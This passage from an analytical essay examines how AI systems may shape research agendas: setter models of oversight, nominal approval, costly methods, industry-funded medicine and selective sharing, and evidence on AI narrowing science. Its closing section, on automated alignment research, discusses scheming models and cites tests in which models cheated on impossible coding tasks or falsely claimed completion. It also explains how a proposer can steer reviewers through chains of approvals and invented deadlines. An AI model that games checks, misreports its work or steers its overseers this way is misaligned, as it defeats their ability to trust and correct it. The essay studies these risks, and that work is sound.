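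A principal can have good reasons to stay uninformed. Raising E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit, because the principal already gets αeB by relying on the agent. With α at 0.6, this value falls from 70 when the agent is informed half the time to 46 when the agent is informed 90 per cent of the time. As the agent improves, even diligent and careful people therefore have less reason to learn about the alternatives.

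Urgency has a similar effect, because investigating delays the project. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who first get involved when the thesis is finished, and by then usually have to accept it. Someone who first sees an AI system's work when a complete research plan is ready for signature is in much the same position.

It is hard to tell from the record of decisions who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates may avoid making proposals they expect to be rejected. A committee that approves 99 per cent of proposals may be approving whatever it receives, or people may be writing their proposals to meet its standards. In the setter model, the overseer never rejects anything, but the right to do so lowers the offer from +10 to +4.

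### Does the final say keep people attentive?

Aghion and Tirole's model is about people, who work less hard on proposals when a superior is likely to overrule them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm with a human employee and an AI system. Unlike in the biologist's laboratory, the AI system does the principal's investigating, so E is the chance that it finds the firm's best project. The firm chooses whether the system or the employee makes the final decision.

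The employee decides how much effort to put into learning about the projects. In the simplest version, this effort equals the employee's chance of finding a good project. It is 1 − E if the AI system has the final say and 1 − βE if the employee has it, where β is the share of the employee's greatest possible benefit that the employee gets from the firm's favourite project. If E is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the chance is 20 per cent when the system decides and 60 per cent when the employee decides. Formal authority triples the employee's effort in this example, which is a good argument for leaving that authority with people.

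However, the employee would have put in full effort without the AI system. If the firm's best project is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 90, the firm gets 90 without the system. With a free system that finds the best project 80 per cent of the time, the firm gets 86 if the employee has the final say and about 84 if the system does, because the employee puts in less effort. A perfect system with the final say would bring in 100.

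These figures assume an employee who always succeeds when working alone, which overstates people's ability. The general result is only that the right to decide gives people a reason to stay informed, and that a good AI system weakens that reason even if they keep the right.

### Repeated proposals and committees

Research involves a long series of proposals. An AI system may suggest a change of method, then a new measure, then a different question, and people may approve each change as an improvement on the current plan. Whether this is dangerous depends heavily on whether one person or a committee approves the changes.

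*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies. Suppose the voters are reviewers and the policies are research programmes W, X, Y and Z. The laboratory currently follows Z. The reviewers decide by majority and rank the programmes as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Z | W | X | Y |
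| Second reviewer | X | Y | Z | W |
| Third reviewer | Y | Z | W | X |

The agenda setter has no vote and likes W best, then X, Y and Z. The setter first proposes replacing Z with Y, and the second and third reviewers approve. The setter then proposes replacing Y with X, which the first and second reviewers approve, and finally X with W, which the first and third approve. Although nobody misjudged any of the programmes, the setter now has its favourite, W, and all three reviewers prefer Z, the programme they started with.

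Ali and colleagues show that looking ahead doesn't help voters here, although earlier researchers thought it would limit the setter's power. Suppose everyone knows that there will be three votes. If the reviewers reject Y in the first vote, the setter can still move them from Z to Y and then from Y to X in the remaining two, so the result will be X. If they accept Y, the result will be W. The first and third reviewers prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. All three would rather agree to keep Z, but they can't commit to that, because two of them will prefer Y to Z when the last vote comes.

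Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. This condition almost always holds in a standard model where policies vary along at least three dimensions and people prefer policies closer to their own ideal. A setter can therefore gain power by adding another issue to a decision about one or two, even an issue already settled in the setter's favour. Research programmes differ in cost, duration, risk and medical value, so a committee that reviews them may well meet the condition.

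The result holds only if the setter alone can make proposals and there is a deadline. Other researchers have found that the setter has much less power if discussion can always continue, which is why Ali and colleagues say that a setter gains from inventing excuses for a deadline. A reviewer with a veto can also keep Z, the starting point, by refusing every change, and so can't end up with anything worse. But if everyone has a veto, a single stubborn reviewer can block a good programme.

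A single overseer with a fixed and correct ranking is also protected from ending up worse off through a series of approved changes. Someone who prefers Y to Z, X to Y and W to X must also prefer W to Z. The overseer may still miss much better options. Institutions often add reviewers to important decisions, and this may well catch more errors. But if the reviewers decide by majority, a series of approved changes can leave them all worse off.

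One person doesn't always have a consistent ranking either. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the reasons for and against several options sometimes fail to single out a best one. It is then unclear what a system that tracks human reasons should do. The lack of a single best option can also give one person the same problem as the committee. For example, the biologist might judge programmes by novelty, feasibility and medical value, and prefer whichever of two programmes wins on at least two criteria. If the criteria rank the programmes as the three reviewers did, the biologist can approve the same three changes and end up with a programme worse than the original on every criterion.

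### When approval becomes a formality

The people in these models read what they approve. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that approval can become a formality unless the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation in practice. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation despite evidence against it. The approver may also take the blame for results that nobody in that position could have controlled. Giving people explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI systems.

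Research on several kinds of work supports the warning. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites studies in which people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder, even though the AI was less accurate on those tasks, and others in which people checked less carefully when they were short of time or had a lot to keep in mind. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes how operators of automated weapons, who have little time and incomplete information, tend to accept the machine's decision passively.

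Bias may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues model a worker who chooses rationally between doing a task alone, delegating it to AI, and delegating it and checking the result. In their example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose that doing the task takes away 2.5 points, and that checking the AI's work as thoroughly as possible takes away 1.

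Two workers might differ only in how well they check. At full effort, the better checker would find half of the AI's errors and the weaker one 23 per cent. The better checker does best to delegate and check fairly hard, which catches 40 per cent of the errors and brings the success rate to about 76 per cent. The weaker checker does best to delegate and not check at all. That worker's success rate falls from 75 to 65 per cent, but the worker is better off because the AI does the work.

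Higher stakes help only somewhat. If the weaker checker's loss from a failure were 14 instead of 6, that worker would start checking but would catch only about 18 per cent of the errors, and the success rate would still be below 70 per cent. The numbers are invented, so the model isn't evidence of how common this is, but it does show that an institution can't assume a worker who is competent at a task will check an AI's attempt at it.

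These problems get worse as the number of proposals grows. A committee with 40 hours to review 20 proposals can spend two hours on each, but with 400 proposals it has six minutes for each. Chin and colleagues give the example of journals swamped with fake submissions, and point out that people can lose control in this way without any AI system gaining it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that effective oversight can be expensive enough to remove much of the benefit of using them.

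There is much less direct evidence about scientists who approve research directions. A scientist about to spend three years on a project has more time and more reason to look closely than an operator who has seconds to respond.

### Where the models fit AI systems badly

Howard Rosenthal later conceded in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, since its predictions depend on assumptions about what the setter and the voters want, what they know, how far ahead they look and what the rules are. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

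The most doubtful assumption is that the proposer has its own aim and pursues it as far as the overseer will allow. A school board may want the largest budget it can get, but an AI system that ranks hypotheses by novelty has no obvious equivalent. Without such an aim, nothing drives its proposals toward the limit of what the biologist will accept. Training the system to win approval wouldn't by itself create that pressure, because in the example a proposal at 0 is as sure to pass as one near +4. The danger would come from training that rewarded both approval and something else, such as heavier use of the developer's products.

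In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal loses whenever the agent's favourite project differs from the principal's, whether the agent is selfish or merely uses a poor measure of what matters. A crude novelty score is enough to lower α, which measures how well their interests align. But one of the model's main reasons for leaving agents alone, that close oversight discourages effort, mostly disappears with AI. Athey and colleagues point out that AI systems have no significant effort costs beyond the cost of developing them, so a biologist who reads all 300 hypotheses won't discourage the system from generating more.

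The proposer's monopoly is also weaker than in a referendum. The biologist can reject the list and ask for another, change the question, or try a different system, and each option improves the fallback. Scientists can give instructions in advance too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agendas that state which considerations should guide an agent and when it must hand a decision back to a person, for example when it is very uncertain or meets an unfamiliar case. None of the models above includes this kind of control. But according to the same paper, an agenda does nothing unless a mechanism makes the agent respond to it, so the tracking condition applies here too.

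The models also treat people's preferences as fixed. Someone who reads only the system's suggestions for a few years may come to find those kinds of question the most interesting. The overseer's ideal would then have moved towards the proposer's. This would count as an improvement in the setter model, because the overseer would be happier with the proposer's offers, even though the overseer might never have chosen that direction on their own.

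Finally, the actual authority may lie with someone other than the model's agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that AI agents don't share the human tendency to build up power beyond their official role. The gap between formal and actual authority remains, though, because the power moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. In the biologist's case, that may be an engineer who decided how to score novelty and set the list to show five hypotheses. It could also be a company that sells the system to a thousand laboratories, and so has an influence over research that previously only large sponsors had. The biologist has no say in those settings and may not know that anyone chose them.

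## Can a research agenda go wrong when every result in it is correct?

Suppose the laboratory that studies liver scarring follows its AI system's suggestions for three years and publishes twelve findings. Other laboratories replicate all of them, and a reviewer could check all twelve papers and find nothing to correct. Each finding is about how a compound changes the amount of scar tissue in a dish, because the system had plenty of data on that and the laboratory can measure it within a week. Nobody has studied whether less scarring helps patients live longer, which is what the funders wanted to know.

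A research agenda is subtly misaligned if each result passes its test, but the choice of questions serves an aim that the overseers don't share or leaves out what they most need to know. The definition depends on what the overseers want, so an agenda that produced the same twelve findings might be excellent for a company that sells tissue tests. An agenda isn't misaligned just because a laboratory studies the right question and, through bad luck, learns little from it.

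Sometimes somebody steers the agenda deliberately, picking questions to serve an aim that the overseers would reject, like the proposer in the setter model. Agendas can also drift without such an aim. A system may suggest questions that resemble those in its training data, its developers may have rewarded it for ideas that are easy to test, or researchers may prefer topics that lead to quick publications. The published papers can look the same either way, but drift is probably easier to correct. If the biologist insists that every third project involve patients, drift will probably lessen, but someone who is steering on purpose will look for patient studies that serve the old aim. Deliberate steering is most worrying in research on controlling AI systems, where the system might have a stake in what people find out.

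### How a cheap method changes the ranking

People can also change an agenda for good reasons, for example because a new method makes some questions much cheaper to answer. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, model this with a formula for the pursuitworthiness of a hypothesis H:

P(H) = EEV(H) − EPC(H)

EEV is the expected epistemic value, meaning the knowledge that people can expect from working on H. EPC is the expected practical cost in time, money and labour. The work can end with people accepting H, rejecting it or remaining undecided, and each outcome has its own value V and probability Pr:

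EEV(H) = V(accept) × Pr(accept) + V(reject) × Pr(reject) + V(undecided) × Pr(undecided)

The expected amount of work is a similar sum, because rejecting a hypothesis may take more work than accepting it. The model doesn't specify what makes knowledge valuable, so people have to decide that themselves.

Suppose the biologist compares two projects that each cost 20 units. The first, on how scarring begins in patients, has a 30 per cent chance of ending in acceptance, worth 100, and a 50 per cent chance of rejection, worth 40. Staying undecided is worth nothing, so the expected value is 30 + 20, or 50. The second, on a protein that already has a large public dataset, has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, worth 60, and a 40 per cent chance of rejection, worth 25, so its expected value is 40. An AI method then cuts the cost of the protein project to 4.

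| Project | Expected value | Cost before AI | Pursuitworthiness before AI | Cost with AI | Pursuitworthiness with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How scarring begins in patients | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| The well-documented protein | 40 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 36 |

The ranking has reversed, although nobody has learned anything new about either hypothesis. A fixed budget makes the effect stronger. With 20 units to spend, the laboratory can fund either the patient project or five cheap projects at 4 units each. Even if each cheap project had an expected value of only 12, the five together would have a net value of 5 × (12 − 4) = 40, compared with 30 for the patient project. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues describe a similar case with 100 hypotheses, in which a method like AlphaFold makes all but the most valuable one much cheaper to pursue. They conclude that scientists may then have good reason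 to set the most valuable one aside.

This is sound advice if the estimates are right and the values can be added together. But a funder who needs to know how scarring begins can't learn that by collecting small facts about proteins, however many there are. Funders also repeat the comparison every year, so if the long-term project never gets cheaper, it may be rejected every time, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

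The estimates may be wrong too. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues use the phrase "illusions of pursuitworthiness" for cases where AI leads scientists to think an idea is more worth pursuing than it is. In the table, estimating the protein project's value at 40 when it is really 33 would be enough to put the wrong project first. They describe three forms of the illusion:

- **Spurious plausibility:** an idea looks better supported than it is. AlphaFold sometimes predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has no fixed shape, which could send a laboratory looking for a mechanism that doesn't exist.
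- **Illusory fertility:** an idea seems likely to lead to more than it will. In a study of research on language processing, ideas from language models proved less fruitful than experts' ideas, even when expert researchers carried them out.
- **Efficiency traps:** scientists pursue an idea because it is quick and cheap. Some structural biologists worry that good predictions of protein shapes will draw effort away from understanding how proteins fold, and that the field will later lack the theory it needs.

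Testing will often expose the first two, but only after somebody has paid for the work. An efficiency trap is harder to notice because it can occur without a failed test or a false claim. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues don't estimate how common any of these illusions are, and they consider the second more speculative than the first.

### Systems that recommend what to study

Some AI systems are built to influence research agendas directly. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* discusses systems that predict coming discoveries or recommend what to investigate, such as Google's co-scientist. Others predict which pairs of concepts will appear together in future papers, or how interesting experts will find an idea. Khosrowi raises four concerns about using such systems to set agendas.

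First, a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a system predicts that researchers will take up 100 listed topics, and they would have taken up 20 of them without the list. If they follow the list and take up 70, the system's accuracy appears to rise from 20 to 70 per cent, but the topics are no better. Developers usually test these systems on past papers, which the predictions couldn't have influenced, so a high score is some evidence that the system has learned how research develops. Once scientists are using the system, a high score may only mean that they follow its recommendations.

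To judge whether the list helped, people would need to know what researchers would have studied without it. Khosrowi distinguishes five possible effects. A system might speed up work that people would have done anyway, lead them to worthwhile work they would have missed, or save them from doing worthless work. It might also draw them into worthless work or displace worthwhile work. If a developer reports only the system's accuracy, people cannot tell which of these effects it had.

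Khosrowi's second concern is that we often don't know what a system has learned to predict. Whether two concepts will appear together in a paper depends partly on whether they belong together, but also on who has funding, who knows whom and what is fashionable. A system trained on published papers has to pick up all of this to predict well. If its developers present likely topics as recommendations, they are treating what scientists will probably do as what they ought to do. Some developers look instead for promising combinations that researchers are unlikely to think of. That avoids copying fashion, but an idea isn't worth pursuing merely because people would have missed it.

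The third concern is that systems trained on existing work may recombine familiar ideas well but rarely suggest a new way of thinking about a problem. Recent mathematics counts against a strong version of this concern. For instance, Claude's 3SUM algorithm overturned an assumption that many researchers had accepted. But if many laboratories use the same few systems, their agendas may still become more alike, however original each system is.

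The last concern is about values, because deciding which disease to study requires judging what matters to people. Khosrowi doubts that people can simply set the aims and leave the system to find the best route to them, because researchers often discover what they care about along the way. Many questions about fairness in machine learning, for instance, arose only as the research progressed. The system's ranking may also contain values that nobody chose, and researchers competing for publications have little incentive to look for them.

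Much of this is familiar, because human committees also follow fashion and favour well-connected applicants. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads the same flaw across many laboratories at once, which is a good reason for concern if a few systems dominate. A shared system also has an advantage, as Khosrowi partly concedes. Developers can, at least in principle, correct a flaw in it, which is much easier than changing the habits of thousands of committees.

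### Industry-funded medicine

Medicine has decades of experience with powerful parties that influence which questions researchers study. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a particularly harmful case. In the 1970s cardiologists believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so they hoped that drugs to suppress the irregular beats would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks to measure. Measuring survival took years and cost far more.

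Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. These researchers used the money to publish a great deal, and went on to write textbooks, organise conferences and advise the American drug regulator. By the 1980s even researchers without industry funding were using the quick measure. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

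The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so the studies could be right about what they measured. But in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a randomised trial that counted deaths, reported that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before working with the companies, so the money hadn't changed his mind. The companies had chosen whom to fund, and the field came to neglect the question doctors most needed to answer.

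One disaster can't show how common such effects are. The best evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It compared studies of drugs and medical devices that the manufacturer had sponsored with studies that had other funding. The review drew on 75 papers, which together covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

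| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 per cent of other studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would. The third ratio is based on only six papers, and a careful reader could catch the fault it measures by comparing a paper's results with its conclusions.

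The last row is more surprising because the sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, reports no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard assessments of study quality can't explain the bias. A checker who relied on those assessments would approve sponsored studies at least as readily as others.

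Part of the gap might exist because companies test products they already expect to work, but they also choose convenient comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. A doctor can't learn from such a trial whether a competitor's drug is better, even if the trial is flawless.

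*The 'snowball effect'* cites a review by Fabbri and colleagues as evidence that industry funding can move entire fields towards topics that serve commercial interests over public health. In a separate study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, Fabbri and colleagues found that about 40 per cent concerned physical inactivity as a cause of poor health, and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Each project on inactivity may have been worthwhile, so the pattern is visible only to someone who looks at many projects together.

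Researchers disagree about how far sponsors have redirected university research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found a bias towards private needs, while others found no significant distortion. Both sets of studies relied on case studies or on asking people, and scientists may not notice what has influenced their choice of topic. The evidence that sponsored trials favour the sponsor is therefore much stronger than the evidence that sponsors have changed the direction of university research as a whole.

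### How selection can mislead a field

Holman and Bruner used a simulation to test whether selection alone could produce such a bias. Twenty researchers compare two treatments, A and B. A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. Each researcher measures success a little differently, so some of them honestly find that B is better. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials and shares the results with colleagues. A company that sells B pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes B look better than it is by more than a set margin.

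When a researcher leaves, a newcomer joins and learns the method of someone already in the field. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials. Suppose five of the 20 researchers use a method that favours B and everyone runs 75 trials. A newcomer then has a 25 per cent chance of learning such a method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, the chance rises to about 44 per cent. After many replacements, methods that favour B can dominate the field.

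The simulated researchers all update their beliefs correctly on the data they see, and the company's money never directly alters those beliefs. Even so, modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on A. Adding an independent agency that funded the most productive researchers made matters worse, because the company's money had made the researchers it favoured more productive. The group did much better when the agency ignored trials paid for by the company. The company had no influence when everyone used the same method, so the bias depends on honest disagreement about how to measure success.

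In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) vary which results reach policy makers without changing how the researchers work. In one version of their model, a new treatment works 55 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. Scientists test the new one on ten patients at a time. Because the studies are so small, about 26 per cent of them have more failures than successes, and a propagandist passes only those on to policy makers.

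Suppose that scientists run 100 of these studies. A policy maker reads 20 of them, chosen at random, and the propagandist sends the policy maker the roughly 21 unfavourable ones from the other 80. On average, these studies cover about 409 patients, and the treatment succeeds in 183 of them, or 45 per cent, so the better treatment looks worse than the old one. Every study was genuine, and the policy maker reasoned correctly from the evidence available.

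Larger studies protect against this. With 100 patients per study, about 13 per cent of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in 1,000 would. For the same reason, propagandists who pay for their own research do best to divide it into many tiny studies. At the extreme, they could test 1,000 patients one at a time and publish only the 450 or so failures. Weatherall and colleagues found that selectively sharing other people's results often works even better, and that fraud is riskier and often less effective than either.

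Selection can mislead people without any bad intention. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study for each side in every round. The policy makers were slower to accept the better treatment, because the even split hid how unequal the evidence was. An AI system that reads every paper and shows people twenty is in much the same position, and a balanced summary could have the same effect.

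These simulations show that selection alone can mislead a field under certain conditions, but not how much of any real error it caused.

### How people found out

The propagandist in the second model is based on the tobacco industry. In December 1953, after newspapers had reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter such findings. Their new research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954. The industry promoted independent studies that suited it. It also paid for other studies and published only the ones that helped its case. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease.

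Scientists established the dangers of smoking through ordinary research, but the public learned the details of the tobacco industry's strategy much later. Lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of the industry's internal documents. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, only these documents have made it possible to examine how the industry shaped research to support its case.

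The problem with the heart drugs emerged differently, when a trial measured deaths instead of heartbeats. Many researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial, which supports Holman and Bruner's view that these researchers were honest. Analysts found the general bias in sponsored trials only when they sorted thousands of trials by who had paid for them, which they could do because most clinical trial reports state their funding.

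So in all three cases, people had to go beyond checking individual studies. Lisa Bero, who worked on the Cochrane review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was still "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". The same would be true if an AI system shaped an agenda, and the task would be harder because researchers rarely report in their papers what part AI played in choosing the question.

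### Is AI narrowing what scientists study?

Without such statements, researchers have to infer the use of AI from the papers. Hao, Xu and colleagues did this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026) by training a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts. They applied the model to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI.

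Hao and colleagues then mapped the papers in an abstract space, with papers on similar topics close together. They drew batches of papers that used AI and batches that didn't, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that AI work creates fewer connected lines of research.

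The first figure compares two groups of papers and doesn't follow science over time, though the study presents it as a reduction in the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so science as a whole could be as broad as ever even if they cluster together. The measure also depends on one extreme paper in each batch, though a second measure, of how evenly the papers were spread, showed a difference in the same direction.

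AI papers were concentrated where data were plentiful, which is the best clue to a cause. A topic's earlier popularity and funding made little difference. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, so they may have strong personal reasons to move towards topics with plenty of data. If so, data and incentives would explain the drift. But scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI was the cause. Their data also mostly cover methods older than today's language models.

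Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research shifted in the opposite direction after AlphaFold, towards proteins that scientists had neglected. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures almost overnight. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then increased by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Laboratories determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and early drug development showed no sign yet of shifting towards the neglected proteins.

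This is better evidence of cause and effect, because the structures became available to everyone at once and changed much more for one group of proteins than for the other. It still depends on the assumption that research on the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Because the increase is relative, it doesn't by itself show how much total research on neglected proteins grew.

The two findings are compatible, and the pursuitworthiness formula suggests why. Many AI methods need a large dataset, so they make it easier to study topics that already have one. AlphaFold supplied missing information, which made neglected proteins easier to study. In both cases, research moved towards the topics that had become easier. Whether an AI tool broadens or narrows a field may therefore depend largely on where it saves people effort.

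Language models that generate hypotheses could have a different effect. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the central puzzle from each of about 120,000 recent preprints and had 26 language models propose hypotheses to solve it. They then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate five of these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to pursue them. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

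The models seldom proposed that an expected effect was absent, for example that blocking a certain protein would make no difference to scarring. The scientists had proposed such a hypothesis in only 0.8 per cent of their papers, but every model did so much less often. In about 91 per cent of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, none of the models did. This affects few papers directly, but it is a clear example of an omission that nobody could find by testing the hypotheses on a list. If researchers never ask whether an effect they take for granted is real, they may base further work on it for years.

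The models did better on variety. Older models that answer without first reasoning through a problem tended to produce similar hypotheses, but Bao and colleagues found no detectable difference in variety between reasoning models' hypotheses and the scientists' own. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their earlier work, and a hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. Bao and colleagues suggest that research could narrow because people pick the safe and familiar ideas from a varied list. In that case, the people checking the ideas would be a source of the narrowing, and a more imaginative model wouldn't prevent it.

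Using AI to choose from the list would bring other problems. When Bao and colleagues asked language models to rate the hypotheses, the ratings matched the experts' poorly, with no correlation above 0.35. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good. One of them gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. A smaller model that Bao and colleagues trained on the experts' ratings did better. In 69 per cent of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that the expert considered more novel. But a model trained to predict which hypotheses experts want to pursue will also learn their preference for safe ideas.

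The scientists knew that an AI system had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses even when they rated them just as highly. The survey also recorded what people said they would pursue, not what they pursued. It tested general-purpose models that answered once, so an iterative system like the co-scientist might do better.

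Bao and colleagues looked for similar patterns in about 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts that reported the absence of an effect had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and more sharply in medicine, where AI is more common. The timing fits the idea that AI use makes such findings less common. But other things changed in those years too, and the analysis doesn't identify which scientists had used a language model to choose their question.

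Better data on AI use would help with that problem, but breadth would still be a poor measure of whether an agenda is misaligned. The scarring laboratory's twelve findings might concern twelve different compounds and count as varied, although none concerns survival. Conversely, a field that concentrates on one virus during an epidemic becomes narrower for a good reason. To find out whether AI had changed an agenda for the worse, researchers could give its recommendations to randomly chosen laboratories and compare what those laboratories studied with what the others studied. They would also need the overseers to list, before the experiment began, the questions that most needed answers.

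## Can AI-run alignment research be overseen by checking its outputs?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Jan Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now writes almost all the research code for alignment work at Anthropic. Many researchers want to hand more of the research to AI systems in stages. Today's systems would help people establish that the next generation is safe, and that generation would help with the one after. People would stay in charge by checking what the systems produced.

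In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that this plan could fail even if the research survived extensive human review. The research output they care about most is the overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. The estimate has to be calibrated, so if people gave each of a hundred models a 1 per cent risk of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming.

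### Why this case is harder than most

The biologist in the liver-scarring example can measure scar tissue, but alignment researchers cannot directly measure whether a very capable model would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, because they cannot safely give it that chance. They have to use proxies instead: testing the model's honesty in made-up situations, looking for warning signs in its internal workings, and experimenting on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the real model in real use.

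Mistakes in alignment research are also harder to correct. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep testing the idea, and being wrong in the meantime did little damage. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, a company may release it before anyone finds the error. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify". By contrast, someone who wants a model to write better code can usually train it, measure the result and try again.

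Finally, the systems that do the research resemble the ones they study. The two may be successive models from one company, trained on much the same data by similar methods. If Claude has a habit that it fails to notice in itself, it may well miss the same habit in its successor.

### How honest research could reach the wrong answer

The argument made by Bowkis and colleagues starts from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success. People can judge many of these reliably. For example, they recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one. The argument concerns the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much with these tasks, because their errors tend in the same direction and don't cancel out. An AI system that deliberately sabotaged the research would make matters worse, but the argument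 doesn't assume sabotage.

Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of such tasks. Someone must decide whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a strong one, and how to combine many separate results into one estimate of risk. Someone must also judge which research directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

Early on, people would make most of the important judgements, while agents wrote code and ran experiments. But even work that looks well defined involves small decisions. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to present what it finds. Later, agents would propose new lines of research and new measures of success, and draft the safety assessments. People would then be in much the same position as a funding body reading the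 final report on a grant. A flaw in an agent's measure would affect every later study that tried to improve a model's score on it.

One way this oversight can fail is that reviewers miss errors in individual results. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so models learn to reproduce any flaws in those ratings. If reviewers are too easily impressed by a large number of test scenarios, for example, training will reward agents for adding scenarios, and similar reviewers will then approve the research. Models already misreport their work when a task is hard enough. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from spring 2026, which included impossible coding tasks. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch many such errors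 fairly easily today, but they expect this to become more difficult as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

The assessment can also go wrong when every individual result is sound, because people may combine the results badly.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why language models behave as they do. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low, but if the theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless.

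Simple numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the reader starts at even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper favours safety 2 to 1, meaning that its result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so ten papers give odds of

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

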